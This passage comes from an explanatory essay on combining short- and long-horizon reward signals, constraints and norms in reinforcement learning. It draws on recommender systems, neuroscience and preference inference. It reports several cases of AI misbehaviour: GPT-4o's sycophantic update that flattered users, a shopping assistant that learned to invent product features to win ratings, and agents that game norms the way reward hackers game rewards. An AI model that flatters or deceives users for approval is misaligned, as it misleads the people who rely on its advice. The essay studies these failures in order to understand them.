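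*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) covers three kinds of limit on total cost. An expectation constraint limits the average total. An almost-sure constraint keeps the total within the budget on every possible run. An anytime constraint applies to the running total at every moment. If returning stolen goods cancels the violation, a person who steals on Monday and returns everything on Friday might satisfy an almost-sure limit on the week's total, but would break an anytime limit on Monday.

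Tracking a budget makes the problem larger, because the agent has to distinguish being hungry with a full allowance from being hungry with none left. McMahan's algorithm keeps the calculation manageable by combining rounding with other approximations. It finds deterministic policies that are as close to the best as the designer asks, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. This result settled open questions about almost-sure and anytime constraints. The method works for any cost that can be calculated recursively, one step at a time. A discounted return can be calculated this way for any γ, so the approach could plausibly be adapted to needs and values with different horizons.

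These methods assume that the agent knows what each action will do, but a learning agent has to filter actions by its estimates. If it underestimates the bed's Q_l by 3, it would reject the bed under a floor of 0 even though the true value is 2. A safety margin above the floor would prevent more violations but would also reject more acceptable actions, sometimes including the bed.

### Putting norms above the agent's own goal

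Researchers in machine ethics face a similar problem when an agent's task, rather than its needs, conflicts with values. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) divides their methods into two main groups. Top-down methods reason from explicit rules, which makes them transparent, but they struggle when the consequences of an action are unclear. Bottom-up methods let the agent learn from penalties for forbidden actions. They handle complicated environments better, but don't guarantee what the agent learns.

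AJAR, a framework that Alcaraz helped to develop, judges an action against a moral value, turns the judgement into a number and combines it with the reward for the task. In a combined reward of this kind, the relative weights determine whether the ethical objective prevails. When the two share a discount factor and the problem is finite, a large enough ethical weight always exists. There are only finitely many policies without chance, so there is a smallest gap between the best policy for values and the next best. Any weight above

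(largest possible difference in need return) / (smallest nonzero gap in value return)

makes every best policy for the sum a best policy for values too. In the running example this is 11/1, so any weight above 11 is safe, though 5 is in fact enough. The designer has then embedded the ethical objective in a single reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm can do the rest.

This is convenient, but it reproduces strict priority, including the night outside. The weight it needs also depends on the range of urgency. If urgency can reach 60 times its usual level, the weight has to exceed 300. An error of 0.02 in Q_l would then count as much as 6 points of need on an ordinary evening.

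Alcaraz also describes norm-guided reinforcement learning, which comes closer to a constraint. The environment labels the states the agent visits. The agent checks these labels against explicit norms to detect its own violations, and it puts compliance before reward. Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, adds advisers that represent different stakeholders. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the learning agent trains on their verdicts.

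The arguments matter because norms have exceptions, and need is among the most common reasons for them. Many people would excuse a starving person for taking bread. A fixed floor of 0 can't allow this exception, because it rejects theft, which has a Q_l of −20, whatever the reason. A system that reasons about exceptions could reduce the penalty or remove the prohibition when hunger is severe.

Exceptions to norms make possible what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, where the agent learns to game the norms instead of following them, much as an agent that hacks its reward earns points in ways the designer didn't intend. Alcaraz's tests distinguish between norms that stop applying because of the agent's actions and norms that stop applying for outside reasons. Suppose theft is excusable only for someone who has gone without shelter for one more step. An agent that waits can then steal without any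 loss on its value signal. A short horizon for needs makes the agent safer in this case. At γ_s = 0.5, the delayed theft is worth 6 on needs, less than the 10 from taking the bed now, so the agent takes the bed. At γ_s = 0.9, the delayed theft is worth 10.8, and if the discomfort of waiting is small enough, the agent goes without shelter to qualify for the exception.

### When every action breaks the constraint

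Suppose the registration office closes, so the agent can no longer choose the appointment or filing. The bed has a Q_l of 2 and theft has −20, so neither meets a floor of 5. The problem is *infeasible*, and the floor alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

If the program ignores the filter whenever it would remove every action, the agent goes back to maximising its needs and steals, even though it could get a bed honestly. A safer rule is to take the action with the highest Q_l, which here is the honest bed. Doing nothing leaves a person outside for the night, so the designer should include it among the actions and score it like the others.

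An agent that learns how much weight to give its values also takes the bed, but the closure affects its later behavior. Each evening in the bed falls 3 short of the floor, which raises the weight by 0.3 when β is 0.1. A weight that starts at 0.7 reaches 9.7 after 30 evenings. When the office reopens, the weight is so high that the agent goes to the appointment and sleeps outside for 12 evenings before the weight falls below 5 and it files papers again. An upper limit on the weight would shorten this period, but if the limit is too low, a severe need can again outweigh the floor.

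Designers can easily check in advance whether a single floor is feasible by computing the best value return the agent could achieve if it ignored its needs, and comparing that with the floor. Separate floors for honesty, security and so on make the check harder. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result that, with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors, checking whether any policy satisfies them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

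Barring the agent from choosing actions at random can make the check just as hard, even when all the constraints share one discount factor. The post proves this with a map of N towns on which the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its home town. Two constraints together require a return of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ). A fixed route achieves this only if the agent comes home every N steps, having visited each town once. Checking whether the constraints can be met therefore means finding out whether such a tour exists, which is known to be a hard problem. An agent with one need signal and one floor on values doesn't face this difficulty, but an agent with several values, each with a different horizon, might.

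When two values have separate floors and no action meets both, the agent can't just choose the action with the highest Q_l, because each value has its own Q_l. Alcaraz describes an architecture called Jiminy that resolves such dilemmas by weighing the preferences and arguments of stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. This makes the trade-off explicit, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each stakeholder gets.

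A floor also doesn't distinguish bad choices from bad circumstances. If the law prevents someone from registering, they may have no action with a Q_l above 5 for years, and under a floor of 5 the agent would treat everything they could do as a conflict with their values. A limit on violations that are part of the action itself, such as lying or stealing, would let them take the bed but still rule out the theft.

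## What have deployed systems shown about short-term and long-term signals?

Several companies run systems that combine immediate and delayed user signals, such as how long someone watches a video, whether they press a thumbs-up button and whether they return the next day. These systems provide evidence about combining signals, but they don't test needs against values. Missing a video doesn't increase a person's need for it, and someone may return to an app out of habit without considering it important.

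### A constraint in a video feed

*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommender from Kuaishou, a large Chinese short-video platform. The main signal is watch time, which the system receives after every video. The others are interactions such as likes, shares and comments, which are much rarer. In the public dataset used for offline tests, users liked 1.6 per cent of the videos they saw and commented on 0.24 per cent. The stated aim is to maximise watch time while keeping each interaction signal above a minimum level.

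The method doesn't apply the floors directly. It works in two stages:

1. For each interaction signal, learn a policy that maximises that signal alone.
2. Learn a policy for watch time, with a penalty for choosing very differently from the interaction policies.

With one interaction policy, the final policy picks each video with a probability proportional to

(its probability under the interaction policy) × exp(A / λ)

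Here A is the video's advantage in watch time over what the current policy would get on average, and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose the interaction policy picks video X 80 per cent of the time and video Y 20 per cent, and Y's advantage is 1 higher than X's. The final policy picks Y 40 per cent of the time at λ = 1, 65 per cent at λ = 0.5 and almost always at λ = 0.1.

The team chose λ in advance and used the same value for every interaction signal, so λ doesn't rise when a signal falls below its minimum, as a learned multiplier would. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in watch time can still outweigh the constraint unless the interaction policy never picks that video.

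The paper's mathematics allows a separate discount factor for each signal, but in the experiments where the paper reports the discount factor, all signals share the same one, either 0.95 or 0.99. The results are therefore about combining signals rather than about different time horizons.

The offline test used logged data to estimate how each policy would have performed. The table compares four methods with a policy that imitates the logged recommendations. "Hate" is a button users press on videos they dislike, so a decrease is an improvement.

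| Method | Watch time | Likes | Comments | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one estimate | +1.70% | +12.57% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| Weighted sum, separate estimates | +1.14% | +11.04% | +5.83% | −8.49% |
| Pareto method | −7.4% | −4.85% | +5.22% | −56.96% |
| Two-stage method | +2.23% | +18.80% | +15.6% | −18.83% |

The Pareto method looks for a policy that can't improve on one signal without losing on another. It reduced hate the most but had the worst watch time, because it gives the main signal no priority. Two ordinary supervised recommenders barely changed watch time (−0.08 and +0.53 per cent).

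Separate estimates helped with "hate", the rarest signal, but did worse on the other three. In another check, with both discount factors at 0.95, separate estimates correlated better with actual results than a joint estimate did, by 0.19 per cent for watch time and 0.14 per cent for interactions. This small gain is more encouraging than what Burda and colleagues found with their two heads.

The live test compared three methods with the ranking model that the platform used by default.

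| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one estimate | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1 per cent in watch time and 1 per cent in interactions as statistically significant. By that standard, the two-stage method improved on the default in three measures, and its loss of comments was not significant. The weighted sum gained almost as much watch time but lost comments. The team trained the models for a couple of days, froze them and measured the results within one day, so the test can't show whether people were more or less satisfied a month later.

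### Learning from when people return

Another Kuaishou system from the same year does use a delayed signal. The system in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) measures how long each user stays away between sessions and tries to shorten that time. It also receives an immediate reward, the sum of watch time in seconds and the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. The team adds to this immediate reward the novelty reward that Burda and colleagues developed for Atari games.

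The system keeps one estimate for return time and another for immediate feedback plus novelty. It combines them in a weighted sum, with both weights set to 1.

The return signal has a discount factor of 1 within a session and 0.95 between sessions, because a session contains many requests for videos. If each session had 20 requests, discounting by 0.95 at every request would reduce the weight on a return ten sessions away to about 0.00004, whereas discounting once per session leaves it at 0.60. A designer of a two-signal agent also has to choose a time unit for discounting, and that choice can matter more than the discount factor itself. The team trained the immediate estimate in a similar way and reports only one discount factor, so the two signals don't seem to have different horizons here either.

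The equal weights may also be misleading. To reduce noise, the team divides each return time by a predicted one and caps the result at 3. But a user who watches for a minute adds 60 to the immediate signal. Unless the team also rescaled that signal, which the paper doesn't describe, watch time could easily dominate a system meant to optimise retention. The team includes the immediate signal as a guide because people who watch and like more also tend to return sooner. But adding it to the reward, unlike potential-based shaping, can change which policy is best.

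In a simulator built from public data, users returned after an average of 1.89 days with the full system, compared with 2.04 days with a standard search over ranking weights and 2.01 with TD3, a general-purpose learning algorithm. A simpler version that learned only from return times reached 2.00 days when it considered just the next return and 1.96 when it also counted later ones at a discount factor of 0.9. Looking further ahead helped a little, but the rest of the improvement came from several changes at once, including the immediate signal, so the simulation doesn't isolate the benefit of having two signals.

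The live test ran for more than 100 days, with the search over ranking weights as the baseline. By the end, users opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, daily users were up 0.2 per cent, one-day retention was up 0.053 per cent, and seven-day retention was up 0.063 per cent. The effects are small, but Cai and colleagues consider a 0.01 per cent change in retention significant. Most measures rose slowly until day 80 and then sharply until day 100. A one-month test would have missed the sharp rise, which Cai and colleagues don't explain.

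### Stand-ins for the long term

Slow, noisy delayed signals remain a problem for later systems. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023), whose successor system *AURO* learns from return times alone, found that the probability of a user returning the next day was about 70 per cent in one week and 81 per cent in the next. That swing is hundreds of times larger than the retention gain in the live test above, so a company can detect such a gain only by comparing two very large groups of users over the same period. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), for example, describes a Kuaishou test on a fifth of the platform's users that found a rise of 0.021 per cent in weekly retention.

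Many teams therefore train on a *proxy*, an early signal that tends to predict the later result. At Netflix, *GenRec* (2026) learns from historical data which kinds of engagement precede long-term satisfaction and gives them more weight in training. The team finds this easier to deploy and maintain than full reinforcement learning. Spotify's *Impatient Bandits* (2025) uses partial feedback as it arrives instead of waiting for the full delayed reward. In a live test, this gave much better estimates of which recommendations people would keep listening to.

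*SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Kuaishou's video search. Its satisfaction reward is zero if the user rephrases the search right after seeing the results. Otherwise, the reward is higher if the user searches again sooner than usual for them, and if they search again the next day. A model learns to predict this reward from the search and its results. The system then adds the prediction to a reward for clicks and long plays, and subtracts 2 if a result near the top is irrelevant.

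The reward for each search already includes a prediction of what happens afterwards, so there is no discount factor for later searches. Satisfaction can't exceed 1, and if the engagement reward can't either, as is usual for scores of its type, their sum can't exceed 2. Together they then can't outweigh the penalty for an irrelevant result, so such a result can't score above zero. This ceiling on their sum has the same effect as a cap on urgency.

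In offline tests, Zhou and colleagues report a predicted retention of 0.817 for their method, compared with 0.803 for AURO and 0.801 for the 2023 retention system. Satisfaction was also higher, at 0.866 compared with 0.847 and 0.840. But a simulator produced the retention figures, and the model that scored satisfaction had also supplied part of the training reward, which favours their method. They also report gains in live tests.

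A proxy can also fail for some users even when average results improve. Pinterest tried a reward with the same one-second threshold for every user. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), overall results on the home feed improved at first, but longer measurement showed that retention and engagement fell among users outside the core group. Further analysis showed that different groups needed different thresholds.

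Changing the reward at Kuaishou changed the results considerably. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes experiments where watch time rose by 5 to 6 per cent but the number of videos viewed fell by more than 13 per cent. With another reward, called P-Score, both measures rose on the main app, but only by about 0.2 per cent. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a later version that increased likes, comments and similar interactions by 9.6 to 29.2 per cent, but reduced views of "cold-start" videos, which are new and have little viewing history, by 44.7 per cent on the main app and 36.7 per cent on a lighter version of the app.

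### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thought had gone wrong.

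OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably made this worse, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

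Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 0.6 towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.4 after either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after both, even though the main signal's own weight hasn't changed.

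OpenAI's tests missed the problem for several reasons:

- The offline tests mostly looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users.
- A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive user data and launched it.

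The user trial and the new reward both measured whether people liked the answers at the time, so the trial couldn't reveal that the reward was making the model too agreeable.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night as a partial fix. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

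In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would still be a weighted sum. In the later post, OpenAI promised something closer to a constraint. It would block launches over problems such as deception or poor personality, even when user trials look good. This would set a minimum standard for the finished model, but not for each answer during training. OpenAI also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and let volunteers try some updates early.

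This is a company's early account of its own mistake. It doesn't include weights, discount factors, or results from training the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the thumbs ratings caused.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested immediate ratings in a more controlled setting. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to earn higher ratings. If people rate advice before acting on it, they have to predict how well it will turn out, and the model can raise its rating by making them too optimistic. The paper's alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, simulates what the user does next and the outcome before collecting a rating.

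The main test uses a shopping assistant. A customer chooses among three products and needs one with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see all the features, but the customer has to ask about them. A purchase that lacks the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

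The assistants were small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcome and gave the ratings, which run from −1 to 1. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with a standard online training method.

| Training feedback | Rating | Customer's actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
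| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the assistant learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Its customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made the average benefit positive, though still far below 1. Even the small model's less accurate simulations helped. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting what it says.

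In one study, 200 people talked to a version of Llama-3-8B through prepared answers, decided whether to buy, and gave one rating before learning the outcome and another afterwards.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical. A company that surveyed customers about the two assistants at the end of the conversation would have found no reason to prefer the honest one. This makes OpenAI's favourable user trial easier to understand, although shopping advice and flattery are different problems.

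How far ahead must the simulation run? Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With rewards between −1 and 1 and a 50-step simulation, the limit is about 0.09 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it is about 120, and the largest possible difference is 200. Hindsight is therefore easiest to provide for outcomes that arrive soon. A customer learns whether a television has 8K resolution when it arrives, but the results of career advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive simulations. Nearly all the training feedback also came from a language model, and the method hasn't been shown to work in a deployed product.

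### Was the rule at fault, or the signals?

One could object that these cases are weak evidence about aggregation. Thumbs-up ratings reward flattery and watch time rewards whatever keeps people watching, so any rule that combined them would give poor results. RLHS supports this objection because it has a single reward and no aggregation rule, yet replacing a bad signal with a better one turned a harmful assistant into a mildly useful one. The P-Score results also support it. In addition, an aggregation rule can't protect something that no signal measures. The version of Kuaishou's system that cut views of new videos learned only from user feedback, and no weighting of that feedback would have directly represented the interests of new creators.

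But the rule made a difference in the 2023 offline test. The weighted sum with separate estimates and the two-stage method received identical signals, yet the two-stage method had about twice the gain in watch time and nearly three times the gain in comments. The team found it too slow to search for the best weight on each signal, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Needing so much tuning is still a drawback of the weighted sum.

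The GPT-4o episode involved both faults. The thumbs signal was biased, though OpenAI still considers it useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If the main signal did penalise sycophancy, as OpenAI believes, training could have required a minimum score on it and used user ratings only to choose among answers that were honest enough, but the weighted sum let high ratings offset the penalty. A minimum score would have worked only if the main signal scored flattering answers clearly below honest ones. The shopping assistant had no such signal during training with immediate feedback, so a minimum on its ratings would have let the false claims through.

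## Can needs and values be told apart in people?

Kuaishou and OpenAI could choose which signals their systems learned from, but anyone who wants to simulate a person, or build an assistant that serves one, has to infer that person's needs and values from brain activity, choices or answers to questions. Brain research suggests that people and animals evaluate rewards over several time horizons at once, but it hasn't found one system for needs and another for values. Researchers can sometimes use choices to separate the two, mainly when they have an independent measure of how urgent the needs were.

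### Two systems in the brain?

*Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* describes people who prefer a small sum now to a larger one later, but change their minds when both sums are further away. They value an immediate reward in full, but multiply a reward that arrives after t days by b × γᵗ, where b is a fixed penalty for any delay and γ is an ordinary discount factor. With b = 0.7 and γ = 0.9999, $11 tomorrow is worth about $7.70 today, so the person would rather have $10 now. If both sums are a year further away, the penalty applies to both. The $11 is then worth about $7.42 today and the $10 about $6.75, so the person prefers to wait for the $11.

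The formula gives the same result as a weighted sum of two estimates of the same reward, one with a discount factor of 0 and a weight of 0.3, the other with a discount factor of 0.9999 and a weight of 0.7. An immediate reward counts in both estimates, and a delayed one counts only in the second. This gave researchers a reason to look for two such estimates in the brain.

*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) followed up an experiment with money that four of the same researchers had published in 2004. In that experiment, 14 people chose between a smaller sum and a larger one that came at least two weeks later, while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and each person received one of the sums they had picked. Several regions involved in reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were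 more active when one of the options was money that same day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which people also use for planning and calculation, responded to choices regardless of delay. These parts were more active than the reward regions when people turned down money that day to get more later.

The 2007 experiments extended these findings from money to a real need. Thirsty people chose between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

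The first result has a simpler explanation, though. If people discount delayed money, a choice that includes money today tends to contain a more valuable option. A region that tracks value in general would be more active during such choices, even if it were not part of an impatient system. The team had tried to rule this out by statistically removing the effect of value, using a constant discount rate of 7.5 per cent a week.

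Other researchers tested the explanation more directly, also in 2007. Participants chose between a fixed sum now and a second sum that varied in size and delay, and the researchers estimated how much each participant valued each delayed sum. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex, all parts of the supposedly impatient system, tracked these individual valuations of delayed money. This seems the better test, because people differ a lot in patience. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* (2020) builds on this work, looking for the discounted value of later rewards in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where earlier studies had found it.

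A 2012 review, *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, lists about ten brain regions involved in choices over time and still finds no agreement on what each contributes. The idea of two systems, one quick and impulsive and one slow and deliberate, remains popular. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards*, a study of brain waves, presents it as a simple explanation of impatience.

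Even if the 2004 result had held up completely, it wouldn't have separated needs from values. Participants compared money now with money later, or a drink now with a drink later, so the options differed in timing and amount but not in kind. To find separate systems for needs and values, an experiment would also have to include values that someone can act on immediately, such as telling the truth, and needs that matter only later, such as next month's insulin.

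### Many horizons for the same drop of water

More recent work has replaced the two systems with a range of time horizons. Dopamine neurons are brain cells whose activity resembles the error term in a learning update, which is the gap between an old estimate and a new one. In the standard theory, these neurons all use the same discount factor. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*.

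In one task, eight mice smelled one of four odours, which signalled that water would arrive after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Masset and colleagues analysed 50 dopamine neurons. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the response of others fell gradually as the delay grew. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. With a discount factor one standard deviation below the average, water 3.75 seconds away has about 2 per cent of its full value, compared with about 38 per cent at one standard deviation above.

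In the other task, mice moved along a virtual corridor and received a reward 7.35 seconds after the scene began to move. Across 90 neurons, activity before the reward rose in some, fell in others, and did both in still others. A range of discount factors explains these differences. The team recorded 43 of the neurons in both tasks on the same day, and the neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the time horizon is partly a property of the individual neuron, but most of the variation remains unexplained. In an interview with Harvard's molecular and cellular biology department, Masset said that researchers had previously taken the variability between neurons for noise.

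Keeping many estimates of one reward would let a brain separate the reward's size from its delay, which a single estimate mixes together. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, a reward of 10 in two steps and a reward of 20 in three steps are both worth 2.5. A second estimate at γ = 0.9 gives 8.1 for the first and 14.6 for the second, so the two rewards can be told apart. In a simulated maze where agents had to learn from few experiences, Masset and colleagues found that an agent with one discount factor made the best choice at most 83 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for an agent with two.

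Time horizons also follow some order across the striatum. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that in rats, dopamine signals get faster from the ventral to the dorsomedial to the dorsolateral striatum, and the discounting of future rewards changes along with them. A gradient across three areas is hard to interpret as one short-term system and one long-term system.

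A mixture of fixed discount factors can also produce the preference reversals that motivated two-system models. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, modelled such an agent, which discounts hyperbolically without a separate impulsive system.

But the mice were working for a single reward. Neurons with short and long horizons both responded to information about a drink, so the animal, like the hyperbolic Atari agent, is a case of one reward at many discount factors. The delays were also under ten seconds, whereas needs and values are supposed to differ over days or years. And the neurons' discount factors did not correlate with the mice's anticipatory licking, so even an animal's visible impatience can't be predicted from the horizons of its recorded neurons.

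*Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the design with one signal per motive. It proposes that animals learn a separate estimate for each type of reward, such as food and water, and weight the estimates by their current needs. An animal that becomes thirsty can then change its preferences at once, without relearning what food and water are worth. The model predicts that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some types of reward than to others. But food and water are both needs, and none of these studies shows that a value such as honesty has its own signal.

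### One choice, three explanations

Perhaps researchers can use people's choices to separate the signals if brain activity isn't enough. Suppose a person can take a bed tonight, for an immediate need reward of 10, or go to a registration appointment, for a value reward of 20 that arrives in five days. A researcher expects this person to have γ_l = 0.9. The appointment is then worth 20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8, so the person should go to it, but they take the bed instead.

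The need may have been stronger than the researcher thought, for example 15 instead of 10. The person may care only half as much about registering, which makes the appointment worth 5.9. Or they may discount more steeply, with γ_l = 0.75, which makes it worth 4.7. Each explanation alone accounts for the choice, and a simulation built on the wrong one would predict the wrong response to a new policy.

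More choices help tell needs and values apart if the conditions change in the right way. In the table, the person faces the same options after a better night, when the need is a third weaker, and then with a faster office, where registration brings its benefit after one day.

| Explanation | Tonight | After a better night | With a faster office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger need | Bed (15 against 11.8) | Appointment (10 against 11.8) | Appointment (15 against 18) |
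| Weaker value | Bed (10 against 5.9) | Bed (6.7 against 5.9) | Bed (10 against 9) |
| Lower γ_l | Bed (10 against 4.7) | Bed (6.7 against 4.7) | Appointment (10 against 15) |

Each explanation produces a different row, so three well-chosen observations are enough to tell them apart. This requires knowing that the need was a third weaker on the second occasion. It also requires that the two changes affect nothing else, which is hard to ensure in real life.

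Asking the person to plan ahead doesn't help distinguish the explanations here. If both options are five days further away and γ_s is 0.5, the bed is worth less than 0.5 under every explanation and the appointment is worth at least 1.1, so all three people would plan to register. A change of mind on the day suggests that the person uses more than one discount factor, but it doesn't show why they chose the bed.

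Distrust is a fourth explanation, and no choice in the table can distinguish it from a weak value. A person who thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the office will register them gives the appointment half the weight, as would someone who cares half as much. There is some evidence that such doubts affect choices. *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* describes an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma in which 82 per cent of one group chose the earlier of two rewards when it was available immediately, but only 37 per cent of another group chose it when it was 26 weeks away. Keren and Roelofsma argued that people see immediate rewards as more certain. When they made both rewards uncertain, the preference for the immediate one weakened considerably. Some of what looks like a low discount factor may therefore be reasonable doubt that promised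 rewards will arrive.

Immediate rewards can also make needs and values hard to tell apart, because a person with a value and a person with a need for safety can make the same choices. In the running example, theft has a return of 12 on needs and −20 on values. Another person might have no objection to theft but fear arrest, giving a return of −8 on needs and 0 on values. With equal weights, both totals are −8, and neither person steals. If the police stopped patrolling, the second person's need return might rise to 12 and they would steal, while the first still wouldn't.

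The aggregation rule is unknown as well. If somebody files the papers and then queues for a bed, the choice fits a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on needs, but it also fits a slack of 3 on values or a floor of 5. The rules predict different choices only when urgency rises. At twice the usual urgency, the weighted sum predicts taking the bed, while the other two still predict filing. A researcher can observe what people do during a cold spell, but it would be unethical to make their needs more urgent for a study.

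### Recovering a ranking from comparisons

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents LORI, a method designed to learn both the reward signals and their order of priority from observed preferences. It is intended for decisions such as cancer treatment, where doctors balance several aims. The data are pairs of alternatives, with a count of how often somebody preferred each one. These preferences may conflict, because one person can be inconsistent and members of a group can disagree.

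For each signal, LORI gives every alternative a reward r. It also learns a threshold ε (epsilon) that a difference in reward has to exceed before it is likely to matter. The probability that A is significantly better than B on a signal is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B) − ε)))

where α sets how consistent the choices are. When A leads by exactly ε, the probability is one half. The probability that B is significantly better comes from the same formula with A and B swapped, and whatever probability is left over means "no significant difference". Then:

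chance of preferring A = chance that A is better on the first signal + chance of no significant difference on the first × chance that A is better on the second

This is a lexicographic rule with slack and some randomness. Because the formula is smooth, LORI can start with a guess at the rewards and thresholds and adjust them gradually until the observed preferences are as probable as possible. It doesn't require specifying in advance which signal comes first.

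Some patterns of choice require two signals. Suppose three alternatives have value scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 and need scores of 4, 2 and 0, and that needs decide the choice when values differ by less than 1. The first alternative beats the second on needs, and the second beats the third on needs, but the third beats the first on values because they differ by 1.2. Hüyük and colleagues use a circle of this kind to argue that one reward isn't always sufficient, since a single reward with a single threshold can never produce one. A person who gets hungrier between choices could also produce a circle, so the researcher would have to collect all three choices with the person in the same condition.

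#### A simulated test

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients, where they knew the doctors' true priorities. Chemotherapy shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated doctors' first priority was to keep the average count at 5 or above, and their second was to keep the tumour small. The reward for the cell count stops rising at 5, so it is a capped signal like the hungry donkey's. The doctors followed the best policy half the time and otherwise chose at random.

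LORI learned from 1,000 comparisons between treatment histories. Hüyük and colleagues tested it against two methods that infer a single reward, one from the same comparisons and the other from the doctors' treatment decisions. They then trained a treatment policy on each method's result.

| Source of the reward | Correct predictions of new preferences | How often its policy was preferred to the doctors' own |
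|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions, one reward | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| Comparisons, one reward | 89.1% | 65.7% |
| Comparisons, two ranked rewards (LORI) | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| True priorities | – | 75.1% |

A single reward predicted almost nine preferences in ten, even though the true preferences had two ranked parts. Researchers who looked only at predictions could easily have concluded that one reward was enough. The difference between the single reward and LORI was larger once an agent acted on what it had learned. The truly best policy was preferred to the single-reward policy in 82 per cent of comparisons, and to LORI's policy in only 62 per cent. The results varied a good deal between the five repetitions, with a spread of 16 percentage points on the 62 per cent figure.

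Even when Hüyük and colleagues generated the preferences from a single reward, LORI still predicted them best, though by a smaller margin. A model with two signals includes the one-signal model as a special case, so it has more freedom to fit the data. Its better fit is therefore weak evidence that a person has two signals.

#### Who gets the liver

The other application used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States. Each time a liver went to one patient, Hüyük and colleagues counted this as a preference for that patient over the others waiting. The data covered 4,070 patients, 3,942 livers and about 2.45 million comparisons. They estimated need and benefit for every patient. Need was greater the fewer days the patient could expect to survive without a transplant. Benefit was the number of days that the available liver would add.

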